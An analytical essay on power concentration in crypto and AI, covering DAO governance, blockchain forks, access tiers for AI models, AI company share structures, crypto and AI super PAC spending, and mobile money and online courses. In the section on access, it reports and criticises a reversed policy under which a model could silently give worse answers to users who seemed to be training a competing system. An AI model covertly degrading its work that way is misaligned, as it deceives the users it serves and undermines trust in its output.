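Hilary Allen, a law professor, wrote in a 2022 article for the International Monetary Fund that when the stablecoin TerraUSD began to fail, its holders looked to the Twitter feed of its founder, Do Kwon, for instructions. A non-profit Kwon had set up lent crypto for a rescue, which allegedly let some of the largest holders cash out at close to full value while smaller investors lost nearly everything. Allen also argued that because blockchains are slow and can't reverse mistaken payments, companies will keep emerging to offer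 something more convenient.

The economists' argument shows that somebody must decide, but not that the group must be small. Thousands of people with similar holdings could vote on an emergency, though they might be too slow. Whether power ends up with a few people depends on how tokens are distributed and who votes, and on those points the evidence from real DAOs mostly supports the critics. A project can also make its code impossible to change. That removes the need to trust whoever has the votes, but then nobody can fix a serious mistake.

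### Copying the code and leaving

Crypto's supporters have a good reply to much of this. The code and the ledger are public, so users who dislike a decision can copy both and carry on under the old rules. A company's customers and minority shareholders can't do that.

In 2016, Ethereum split into two blockchains after an attacker exploited a flaw in an investment fund called The DAO and took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million. The code permitted the withdrawals, so people had to decide whether to reverse them. Most of the community switched to new software that returned the money. Those who thought nobody should rewrite the ledger kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic. Everyone who had owned ether before the split then had the same number of coins on both blockchains.

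Nobody could force the minority to accept the decision, which is a check on control. However, Ethereum Classic has only ever been worth a small fraction of Ethereum. A blockchain is useful largely because other people use it, and copying the software doesn't bring them along. Stablecoins also make leaving harder. If a blockchain splits in two, each copy will have its own set of USDT, but Tether has enough assets to back only one, so its choice of which to back could decide which copy survives.

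The threat to leave works best when many people would leave together, or when they can take what they need with them. Traders could easily move from OpenSea to Blur because their NFTs were on the same public ledger. A single unhappy Ethereum user can copy its code and ledger, but would have nobody to trade with on the copy.

### Who gets the strongest AI models

Customers of a closed AI model can't copy it. The provider sets the price, decides which uses to forbid, chooses who gets its strongest models and can close accounts.

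In November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model, which it described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to the general public and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic decides who may use Mythos, and the cost of training doesn't explain why most people can't, since both versions are the same model underneath.

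The safety case for letting providers control access is fairly strong. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software is useful to the hospital and to a criminal who wants to attack it, and the two might type the same question. If the provider checks who is asking, defenders can get help that attackers can't. The provider can also withdraw access if it made a mistake, which it can't do once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

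The same policy can exclude people with good reasons to want access. An independent researcher or a small clinic may find it harder to qualify than a large company with a security department, though attackers may target both. A business that gets the stronger version may gain an advantage over a competitor that was refused.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he objects to letting a handful of private companies decide who can work with the best models and what research they may do. His example is an Anthropic policy, reversed after criticism, that could silently make the model's answers worse when users seemed to be training a competing system. Konwinski objected less to the company's choice than to the fact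 that it "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

It is a good example because the policy restricted would-be competitors, not just people trying to build weapons. A company might argue that copies of its model would lack its safeguards, but it also has an obvious commercial interest in preventing copies. The secrecy made this worse, because customers can't complain or go elsewhere if they don't know they are getting worse answers. An Ethereum user who distrusts Infura can, with some effort, check its answers against the ledger, but a Claude user has no similar record.

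Konwinski proposes a research commons, a shared institution with enough computing power and access to strong models for outside scientists to work at the frontier. He argues that more researchers would find more mistakes, as they did in medicine and aviation. This is convincing for flaws in the models but less so for deliberate misuse, where one malicious user can do great harm however many honest ones there are. A commons with dangerous models would also need to decide whom to let in, though it could do so more openly than a company does and without a product to protect.

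The GENIUS Act describes who can issue a lawful order to freeze stablecoins. When an AI company refuses someone access to a model, by contrast, it is usually applying its own policy, and the applicant has no obvious outside body to appeal to.

### Who can outvote whom

Because AI companies make so many of these decisions themselves, it matters who controls the companies. At Anthropic, buying shares gives investors very little say. The company's IPO filing set out five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The co-founders' special share carries a narrow majority of the votes on general matters, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined.

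The Long-Term Benefit Trust, however, chooses most of Anthropic's board, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body that holds the company to its mission. The trust appoints its own new members, such as Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Its members can therefore resist investors who want faster profits, but neither the public nor Anthropic's customers elect them.

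The trust's power is also limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that it will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. On his reading, it is a weak check on the founders, though it becomes stronger if they lose the staff's support.

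A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls OpenAI. Under the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them, even though it owns only about a quarter of the shares. Microsoft owns slightly more but has no such right. However, at the time of the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

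Formal powers may also fail when they are needed. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within a week. The board had the votes to dismiss him, but it couldn't have kept the company together if it had stood by its decision.

The other large developers have more conventional arrangements. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have about half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, through similar shares. Other investors can sell their shares but have little chance of changing the leadership.

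In most DAOs, anyone with enough money can buy votes, as the traders at Compound did. Anthropic's share structure prevents this, since even Amazon's and Google's large stakes carry no votes. But it also prevents anyone from buying enough shares to replace the founders if they make bad decisions. Neither system gives people votes just for being users, although a DAO's users can at least buy some tokens.

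### Leaving an AI provider

Users can still leave, and in one important respect this is easier with AI than with a blockchain. A chatbot doesn't become less useful when other people stop using it, so someone can switch from ChatGPT to Claude without others having to switch too.

| Way of leaving | What the user keeps | What the user may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a blockchain | The code, the ledger and a matching balance | Most other users and much of the token's value |
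| Switching to another closed model | Their own files and most of their skills | Saved history, familiar tools and any special access |
| Using an open-weight model | A version that nobody can withdraw | A few months of progress, and money for hardware or hosting |

When several companies offer similar models, customers can escape high prices or poor service by switching, but switching does little against a rule that all the companies adopt. If every leading developer refuses to help with some kind of biology, a researcher who leaves one will meet the same refusal at the next. The public may want that when the danger is real, but if the companies are being too cautious, customers can't correct the mistake by switching.

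A business may also find it harder to switch AI providers than an individual does. It might have spent months testing a model, connecting it to company records and training employees to use it. The provider can then raise its price by slightly less than the cost of switching and still keep the customer.

Downloading an open-weight model is the closest thing AI has to copying a blockchain. Marlinspike's point about servers still applies, since most people won't want to run a large model themselves and will pay a company to do it. But any host can offer the same model, so customers can switch if one raises its prices or blocks a lawful use. That gives each host much less power than OpenSea had over what appeared in Marlinspike's wallet.

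Unlike a copy of a blockchain, a downloaded AI model may not be the latest version, because its developer decides what to release. If developers stopped releasing open weights, the existing open models would keep working but gradually fall further behind the newest ones.

Leaving also doesn't help people who were never customers. If an employer rejects a job applicant based on an AI model's output, the applicant can't switch to a different model, because the employer chose it. The same is true of a patient whose insurer uses AI to assess claims. These people would need a say in the rules, through the law or some other public process.

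## How gains became political influence

The law can give people a say over technology that they never chose to use. But the companies that own the technology also want to influence the law, and they have much more money to do so. In the US, they can spend that money through super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

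### Who paid for crypto's campaigns

Forbes counted 17 crypto billionaires in 2025, according to the economist Paul Krugman (2025). A few, notably the twins Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, bought bitcoin early. Most founded or ran companies that manage crypto for other people. Regulation matters a lot to those companies because it can determine what they may sell and how much they must spend on protecting customers.

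Fairshake, the largest network of crypto super PACs, gets most of its money from crypto companies and investors. *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (Moore, 2026) lists its top donors as the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm where Chris Dixon is a partner. Duong (2026), a researcher at a group that campaigns for tighter financial rules, found that Coinbase, Ripple and Uniswap supplied about three-quarters of the $106 million Fairshake had raised since January 2025. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in all three companies.

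The Winklevoss twins set up their own super PAC and gave it around $21 million in bitcoin, so their profits from early ownership went directly into politics. Coinbase's customers helped fund Fairshake through their trading fees but had no say in which candidates it supported.

### Fairshake in 2024

Fairshake spent more than $133 million on the 2024 elections. Of its two affiliates, Defend American Jobs supported Republican candidates and Protect Progress supported Democrats. Duong found that Fairshake spent heavily in primaries, usually those of the party likely to win the seat. Where one party always wins, its primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. Advertising may also have more effect in primaries because fewer people vote in them than in general elections.

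Fairshake's advertisements didn't mention crypto. They only needed to turn voters against a candidate, for whatever reason. Coinbase had described 50 million Americans as a potential bloc of crypto voters, but a columnist for Fortune (2024) took the omission as a sign that the industry didn't really believe in that bloc.

Fairshake's biggest target was Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate banking committee and had criticised crypto. It spent about $40 million to help his opponent, and Brown lost. It also spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, a New York congressman, as Piper (2026) recounts in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*. Porter and Bowman also lost.

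Fairshake said in a statement on Brown's defeat that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). That claim is hard to verify. Brown lost by less than four points on the same day that Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11, so he did much better than his party's presidential candidate despite the advertisements. In a race that close, the advertisements may have made the difference, but he could also have lost without them.

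The industry only needed other politicians to believe that Fairshake had caused Porter's defeat. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said in 2024 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Talking Points Memo's *Why Are Any Democrats Supporting a Bill* describes how Fairshake signalled that year that it might target a Senate candidate in Maryland as it had targeted Porter. Within days Angela Alsobrooks, a Democrat in the race, had filled in a questionnaire from Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group that Coinbase launched. She admitted that she had never traded crypto and agreed with each of the industry's points. She won, and later cosponsored the industry's first big law. She may have come to hold those views sincerely, but the timing suggests that a threat can change a candidate's position before anyone pays for an advertisement.

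### What Congress passed and what it refused

That law, the GENIUS Act, set rules for stablecoins. The Senate passed it 68 to 30 in June 2025, with 18 Democrats in favour. Krugman argues that the industry used campaign money and personal payoffs to gain legitimacy from the law without giving up anything of substance.

If Fairshake influenced the result, it most likely did so through the Democratic votes. A bill usually needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so if nine of those 18 Democrats had voted no, the GENIUS Act would have been one vote short. Nobody knows how many of them would have opposed it without Fairshake. Some may have thought weak rules for stablecoins were better than none, and Trump and nearly all Republicans supported the bill anyway.

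The industry wanted a second law, the Clarity Act, even more. It would have split oversight of crypto between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which would have had most of the control, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Critics said the industry was trying to escape serious scrutiny, which it denied. The House passed a version in 2025, but on 15 September 2026 the bill got only 49 of the 60 votes it needed to move forward in the Senate (CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*).

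No Democrat voted for the bill, even though the industry had regularly threatened a repeat of Ohio, *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reported. Jon Ossoff, running for re-election in closely divided Georgia, voted no. So did Alsobrooks and Ruben Gallego, a Democrat whom Fairshake had supported in 2024. NOTUS's *Senate Punts Crypto Bill, But Regulation Fight Likely Before Midterms* reported that Alsobrooks and Gallego had voted for the bill in committee but wanted a rule on officials' crypto businesses first. Trump had by then disclosed more than $1.4 billion in income from crypto. Three Republicans also opposed the bill because it might reduce lending by community banks, and the banking industry has lobbyists too.

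Fairshake's money may have helped to win votes when supporting crypto carried little political risk for Democrats. It wasn't enough once a vote for crypto looked like a vote for the president's private business. The CLARITY Act could still come back, as two House Democrats have talked about a revised version in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (2026).

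### Why the win rates mislead

Krugman also cites as evidence of crypto's power that the candidates it backed in 2024 won 53 of 58 races, or 91%. But a group could reach that win rate with advertising that had no effect, by mostly backing likely winners. Suppose it supports 80 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and ten who each have a 50% chance. It can expect 76 of the 80 and five of the ten to win, for a total of 81 out of 90, or 90%.

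Fairshake's choices in 2026 looked similar. A spokesman claimed 86 wins in 93 races. White, the crypto critic who reviewed Dixon's book, also tracks the industry's political spending. Her count differs slightly, and she separates the easy races from the others.

| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Races | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
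| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All | 92 | 84 | 91% |

About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to the losing side, because the competitive races were also the expensive ones. Many of the other races cost little, with crypto groups spending about $150,000 in each of 26 seats, according to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026).

White thinks the groups support likely winners partly to reward loyalty and partly to improve their record. The spending may still gain them influence over members of Congress, because a candidate who would have won anyway will vote on crypto bills and may remember who offered help. But a high win rate isn't evidence that Fairshake can decide who gets elected.

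### AI investors copy the model and split

In August 2025, some of the same investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC for the AI industry, with around $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors. Like Fairshake, Leading the Future has one affiliate for each party, and Moore reports that the two networks share staff. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single national framework that would override the states' AI laws.

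Other donors in the industry favoured AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports state AI safety laws and has ties to three super PACs (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*). Anthropic later said that it hadn't intended the money for federal elections. The non-profit doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell who paid for the super PACs' campaigns. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple, also funded a super PAC that favours AI regulation. Ripple was one of Fairshake's main donors, so crypto money went to both sides of the argument about AI.

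The two camps fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First's network spent about $15 million for him. The attack ads linked Bores to the data company Palantir's work for immigration enforcement, although one of Palantir's founders was a donor to Leading the Future. The ads hardly mentioned AI regulation.

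Piper, writing the day before the vote, argued that the plan had already failed. She thought Fairshake's method worked because few voters cared about crypto, whereas many now care about AI, so an attack from AI investors could make a candidate more popular. Bores then lost, and Leading the Future had kept one opponent out of Congress. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and was not a clear ally. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quoted a critic who credited the backlash with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of winning.

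This split is an important difference from crypto, where the biggest donors mostly wanted the same thing. People who favour regulation may welcome the spending on their side, but political influence was still concentrated. Most of the known money in both camps came from a few companies and very rich people, who chose which candidates and issues to spend it on.

### The 2026 elections

Crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million on the November 2026 midterms, about $170 million of it from crypto. The morning after the election, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) listed the results of the first twelve competitive races called. The side the industries backed had lost nine and won two. In the twelfth, groups from opposite sides of the AI debate had spent for and against the same candidate.

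Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, although crypto groups spent more than $64 million to defeat him, the most they have ever spent on one race. In Wisconsin, Bryan Steil, who chaired a House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat. White's later article reported that Fairshake had lost three of its four competitive general election races. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham for Senate, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

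However, all nine losers on White's list were Republicans, and 2026 was a very good year for Democrats, who did about four points better nationally than the polls had suggested, according to *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026). Crypto groups had spent $125.5 million of their $170.5 million helping Republicans, so they were bound to lose a lot of races in such a year. Some of the nine races are also weak evidence about the power of money because the industries spent so little on them. They spent a total of $81,000 in Kansas, which is tiny for a Senate campaign.

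Brown's two elections are probably the best comparison available. He lost in 2024, when Fairshake spent $40 million, and won when crypto groups spent over $64 million. The national mood explains both results better than the advertising does. That makes Fairshake's claim to have removed him look weaker, but doesn't prove the advertising had no effect in either year.

The money had more effect in primaries. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries in 2026, and $30.8 million of that supported winners. Their failures included a $10.3 million attempt to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic Senate nomination in Illinois. Some of the successes may have been easy. The crypto and AI groups spent $6.4 million to help Christian Menefee defeat Al Green, a crypto sceptic, in Texas, but Duong notes that many observers expected Menefee to win anyway.

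White argues that the midterms weakened the industry's hold on Congress, because much of that hold depended on fear. This is plausible for crypto, but it is harder to tell how many politicians the AI groups have deterred from speaking about regulation, since those who stay quiet never become targets and so don't appear in the results. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quoted advice that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing". The donors can also afford to try again, since the whole $250 million is less than 0.3% of what Anthropic alone received from its IPO.

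### Influence between elections

The two industries obtained much from government that election results don't show. Under President Biden, the SEC took an aggressive approach to crypto companies. Trump appointed Paul Atkins, a former adviser to the industry, to lead the agency, and it changed course without a new law from Congress. The defeat of the Clarity Act left that change in place, although a future president could reverse it.

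AI companies that wanted to stop state regulation also got help from the White House. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them (Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026)). Leading the Future wanted Congress to override the states' laws permanently, but the order put pressure on states nearly a year before the midterms.

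Donors can also give to the president's political operation. MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, had $347.8 million at the end of March 2026, more than Fairshake and Leading the Future combined. Moore lists Brockman, Andreessen, Horowitz, Elon Musk and the Winklevoss twins among its donors. Some officials also have family ties to the industry. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used to run Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm with large crypto investments. His sons now run the firm, which gave $10 million to a crypto super PAC.

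Business deals with an official are potentially more troubling than campaign donations because the official can keep the money. In Krugman's example, the crypto billionaire Justin Sun announced in 2025 that he was buying another $100 million of the $TRUMP token while he was trying to settle a civil fraud case with the SEC. The purchase doesn't prove that he got anything in return. But anyone can buy the token in any amount, which gives people who want a favour an easy way to enrich the president.

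### Crypto wealth and oligarchy

Krugman sees crypto as a faster version of something already happening in America. In his account, the industry made money by selling people investments they didn't understand, and a small group kept much of it and used it to buy political protection. He cites the GENIUS Act and Trump's change of mind. Trump said in 2019 that he was "not a fan" of cryptocurrencies, but later promised to make America a "Bitcoin superpower".

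Krugman wrote this in August 2025, when crypto had hardly lost a political fight. The Clarity Act vote shows a limit to the industry's influence that he didn't foresee. The business interests that helped make Trump an ally also gave Democrats, including some the industry had helped, a reason to vote against it.

In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), the law professor Julie Cohen defines oligarchy as extreme concentrations of wealth that their owners use "to obtain and protect durable personal advantage". An oligarch's power comes from a fortune and survives a change of government, unlike a committee chair's, which ends with the job. Cohen thinks technology billionaires have two further advantages. Share structures like Mark Zuckerberg's let them keep control of their companies as they grow, and billions of people depend on the services those companies run.

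Ordinary companies often try to "capture" a regulator, which means getting it to serve them instead of the public, but Cohen argues that technology oligarchs want to rebuild the institutions. On her reading, they talk about decentralisation but still need a strong, wealthy state because they make money from it. They want to move functions such as finance and public administration onto systems they control. She includes decentralised finance and the quest for artificial general intelligence among these projects.

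Her theory helps explain why a bad election may not matter much to people like this. Brown's victory didn't reduce anybody's fortune or change who controls Meta. Her claims about what the oligarchs want are harder to establish, and she calls part of her account speculative. The contest over Bores also suggests that they don't have a single plan, since rich people in the same industry spent millions to defeat each other. But they could disagree about regulation and still share an interest in keeping such decisions among themselves.

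### AI firms and Gilded Age railways

Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption* (2026), compares AI companies with the US railways of the late 19th century, during the Gilded Age. Between 1870 and 1890 the country spent 2.24% of its GDP each year on railways. One economist forecasts that it will spend 3.63% a year on AI data centres between 2025 and 2032, or $10.3 trillion in all. Only a few companies can raise that much money, and Zuckerman expects them to gain political power, as the railway companies did.

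Railway and industrial owners formed alliances called trusts, which let them charge monopoly prices, and they bribed politicians not to interfere. Railway owners also had power that didn't depend on bribes, because their choice of route could determine whether a town's land became valuable or worthless. Zuckerman sees a parallel in AI systems that people use to find information, because the companies behind them could influence users' choices without users noticing. Such a company might affect an election without giving money to anyone.

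The railways greatly benefited people who owned no part of them. They cut the journey from the east coast to California from three months by wagon to under four days, and they let farmers in the west sell cattle and grain to cities thousands of miles away. But political influence became more concentrated even as these gains spread widely, and AI could easily follow the same pattern.

Most people can choose between several AI models, whereas a farmer with only one railway nearby had to pay what it charged. That choice might not last if the AI boom ends badly. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those that followed the railway boom could let the dominant firms absorb their weaker rivals, unless regulators act first.

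The Gilded Age eventually ended. Zuckerman credits the secret ballot, ballot initiatives that let citizens vote directly on laws, and journalists who exposed corruption, but these reforms took decades. Reformers had some leverage throughout because politicians needed votes and the railways needed workers. The owners of a largely automated economy might need workers much less. Voters have already used ballot measures against the AI industry. On the day of the 2026 midterms, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state votes, according to Stan.

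## Other technologies that were meant to widen access

Railways and crypto both left a few people with a lot of power, but two examples are not enough to show what usually happens. Many other technologies were also meant to widen access, and some did better than crypto. Two writers have argued that disappointment is normal, for reasons that have little to do with any particular technology.

### Why a tool for everyone can favour the strong

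In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, Toyama (2011) argues that technology multiplies what people are already able and willing to do, but can't supply ability or intention they lack. He asks readers to imagine a university researcher and a poor farmer from a remote village who each get a computer, an internet connection and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more because of better education, contacts and confidence.

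Toyama thinks such gaps tend to grow. People with money can buy more technology, companies design products for them, and they usually have more of the skills that make it useful. They are also more likely to use it in ways that raise their income. Toyama warns against blaming those who don't, since most people want entertainment after a 14-hour day of menial work.

Toyama's main example is the telecentre, a kind of internet café that charities, companies and governments set up in poor villages. Promoters in India wanted one in each of the country's 640,000 villages. Most telecentres couldn't cover their running costs of more than $100 a month, and many closed within a few years. The few that did well nearly always had a devoted charity or a talented entrepreneur behind them. Toyama admits the research on telecentres wasn't very rigorous. A reply in Boston Review pointed out that most projects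 fail even in Silicon Valley, so a high failure rate may matter less than what the successes achieve.

"Multiplies" can mean several things, and they have different consequences for inequality. Suppose one person earns $100 a day and another earns $20.

| Effect of the technology | Richer person | Poorer person | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $20 | 5.0 | $80 |
| Adds $10 to each income | $110 | $30 | 3.7 | $80 |
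| Raises both by 50% | $150 | $30 | 5.0 | $120 |
| Raises the richer by 50%, the poorer by 10% | $150 | $22 | 6.8 | $128 |
| Raises the richer by 20%, the poorer by 50% | $120 | $30 | 4.0 | $90 |

Toyama expects the outcome in the fourth row, where the rich gain proportionately more. But in every row, the poorer person is better off than with no technology. Amplification is therefore a theory about inequality and doesn't imply that poor people gain nothing.

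Seth Frey, who studies how groups govern themselves, argues in *Why decentralization is always ripe for co-optation* that a tool open to everyone is also open to people who are already powerful, so it can help small and large players at once. He thinks the useful question is "who will it help faster?" For most such technologies, including crypto, his answer is the people already on top.

Frey supports this with his research on US basketball. Leagues have spent a century changing their rules to keep teams evenly matched, because fans lose interest when the same teams always win. Frey looked at sets of three teams where team A beat team B and team B beat team C, and checked whether A also beat C. This became more likely over the century, which he takes as a sign that the gaps in skill between teams had grown. He argues that if the strong pull ahead even when somebody has the power and the motive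 to stop them, a new tool alone won't hold them back. He wants regular redistribution, such as taxes.

Results can also become more predictable when the gap between teams stays the same. A team that wins 52% of points would win about 61% of games lasting 51 points, but about 71% of games lasting 201 points, because luck evens out over a longer game. Higher scoring could therefore have produced part of the trend. We also can't tell from the trend how unequal the teams would have become without the leagues' rules, which may have slowed the growth in inequality considerably.

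Frey's question is still a good one to ask of any particular technology, as long as somebody has measured who gained.

### Mobile money in Kenya

M-PESA, which the phone company Safaricom launched in Kenya in 2007, lets people send money by text message. A customer gives cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who credits the customer's phone account. The customer then sends the money to a relative, who collects cash from an agent nearby. Supporters promised that M-PESA would bring people without bank accounts into the financial system, and it clearly widened access. By 2016, at least one person in 96% of Kenyan households used it, and the country had 110,000 agents and 2,700 cash machines.

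Those figures come from Suri and Jack (2016), *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, which also studied whether M-PESA reduced poverty. Suri and Jack counted how many new agents opened within a kilometre of each household between 2008 and 2010, rather than comparing users with non-users, because users were already richer and better educated. Safaricom had so many applications from would-be agents that it approved them with little regard to local conditions, so the number that opened near any given household was close to random.

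They then estimated, for household *i* in location *j*,

*y*ᵢⱼ = *a* + *b*Δ*A*ᵢⱼ + *f*·*X*ᵢⱼ + *g*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Here *y* is an outcome in 2014, such as consumption per person, and Δ*A* is the number of agents the household gained. *X* covers the age and gender of the head of the household, *g* accounts for everything that households in the same location share, and *e* is what remains unexplained. The aim was to estimate *b*, the effect of one extra agent.

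One additional M-PESA agent was associated with 1.2% higher consumption per person, or 3.1% in households headed by women. For households headed by women, gaining six agents rather than none raised consumption by about 18.5% and reduced the share living on less than $1.25 a day by 9 percentage points. About 43% of the whole sample lived on less than that amount. Suri and Jack estimated that M-PESA had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenya's households, out of extreme poverty.

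In *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, Gubbins thought the study was strong but its headline was too bold. The survey began with 3,000 households and ended with about 1,600. It left out the poorest parts of the north and later dropped Nairobi, and nearly two-thirds of the original households were in towns. The number of agents also grew at different rates depending on how many people already used banks, so the rollout wasn't completely random.

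He also noticed that when Suri and Jack looked at growth in consumption between 2008 and 2014, instead of its level in 2014, the overall effect disappeared. Households headed by women still gained, but those headed by men seemed to lose slightly. One explanation is that M-PESA made it easier for better-off relatives to support single mothers, who run most of the households headed by women. In that case M-PESA would have spread income more than it increased it. Spreading income is a smaller achievement than economic development, but it is close to what people usually hope a democratising technology will do.

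In *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere reject the findings altogether. They say the study had no control group, and they argue that many of the small businesses women started with M-PESA's help must have failed or taken customers from their neighbours. They also point to rising debt, since M-PESA users can borrow within seconds and some gamble the money away.

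Some of this criticism is unfair. Suri and Jack used households that gained few agents as a comparison group, and they measured consumption in 2014, by which time many businesses from the early years would already have failed. They also surveyed households near agents whether or not those households used M-PESA, so a shopkeeper who lost customers to a new rival could appear in the data. But the study only compares households within the same location, so it would miss losses that spread evenly across a location. The debt problem is also real, and consumption is a poor measure of it because people can borrow to consume more for a while.

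A replication published by 3ie, which supports research on development programmes, confirmed an earlier finding by Suri and Jack that M-PESA users got more help from relatives after a misfortune. It didn't test the poverty result.

Profits and control did not spread in the same way. Safaricom had 89.1% of mobile money subscriptions in March 2026, according to the Communications Authority of Kenya's *Third Quarter Sector Statistics Report for the Financial Year 2025/2026* (2026). By June it had 88.8% of 54 million accounts, according to Techweez's *Mobile Money Accounts Hit 54 Million as M-Pesa Holds 88.8% Share* (2026). That gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 0.8, close to a monopoly. Telecompaper's *Airtel Money Kenya plans new merchant tools to continue market share expansion* reports that Safaricom's rival Airtel Money grew its share from just over 3% to nearly 11% in under five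 years, so a newcomer can evidently grow much faster than the leader without ending its dominance.

Safaricom made $620 million in profit in 2019. Bateman and colleagues complain that most of its profits go to foreign shareholders, although Kenya's government then owned 35% of the company. In December 2025 the South African company Vodacom agreed to raise its stake from 35% to 55%, which included buying 15% from the government for $1.6 billion. Four Kenyans sued, arguing that the price was too low and that the public had too little say. The High Court annulled the government's sale, and Vodacom was appealing in November 2026 (Mawson (2026), in *Vodacom’s $1.6bn Safaricom stake heads to appeal*). The public had some influence over who controls Safaricom through the courts, rather than through using M-PESA.

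Toyama predicted in 2011 that mobile phones would keep favouring richer people. If Suri and Jack are even roughly right, M-PESA is an exception, at least among its users. Toyama's own theory suggests that this is because M-PESA amplified something poor people could do as well as rich ones. Basic phones were cheap, sending a text took little skill, and Kenyans already wanted to send money to their families. M-PESA still helps people more if they have relatives with money to send.

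### Free university courses

Free massive open online courses (MOOCs) had much less success reaching people who had been left out. In 2012 Harvard and MIT founded edX, a non-profit website where anyone could take their courses. Supporters hoped MOOCs would transform higher education and make up for differences in family income.

*Democratizing education?* (Hansen and Reich, 2015) used American participants' addresses from 68 of these courses to look up their neighbourhoods in census data. Higher Ed Dive gives the number of participants as 164,198. For every $20,000 of extra median income in a neighbourhood, the odds that a resident took part rose by 27%. If that pattern holds across the range, someone from a neighbourhood where the median income was $60,000 higher had about twice the odds. The odds also rose by 69% for each extra year of average schooling in the neighbourhood.

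Gaps also appeared among people who had signed up. Among similar teenagers on the same course, those with a parent who had a bachelor's degree had about 1.75 times the odds of earning a certificate as those whose parents had less education (Science Codex's *Even for free online education, socioeconomic disparities remain*). The gaps were wider among younger people, for whom a course might have made the most difference.

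A neighbourhood's income is only a rough guide to a participant's own, since a poor student in a rich area would count as rich. But this mismatch can't explain why certificates show a similar pattern by parents' education.

*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) examined 261 edX courses with more than 5.6 million learners from 2012 to 2018. More than half of those who registered for a course never opened it, and the share returning for a second year fell from 38% to 7%, according to Times Higher Education's *Online university courses for the masses fail to materialise*. More than 80% of learners came from countries with high or very high scores on the United Nations' development index, according to Harvard Magazine's *Will future online education become limited to professional degrees?* (2019).

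Those countries, which include China and Brazil, had about half of the world's people, so the imbalance is large but less extreme than it seems from the 80% figure. Up to a million learners still came from poorer countries, and many of them could never have gone to Harvard. Students also lose little by dropping out of a free course, so low completion rates are weaker evidence of failure than they would be at a university.

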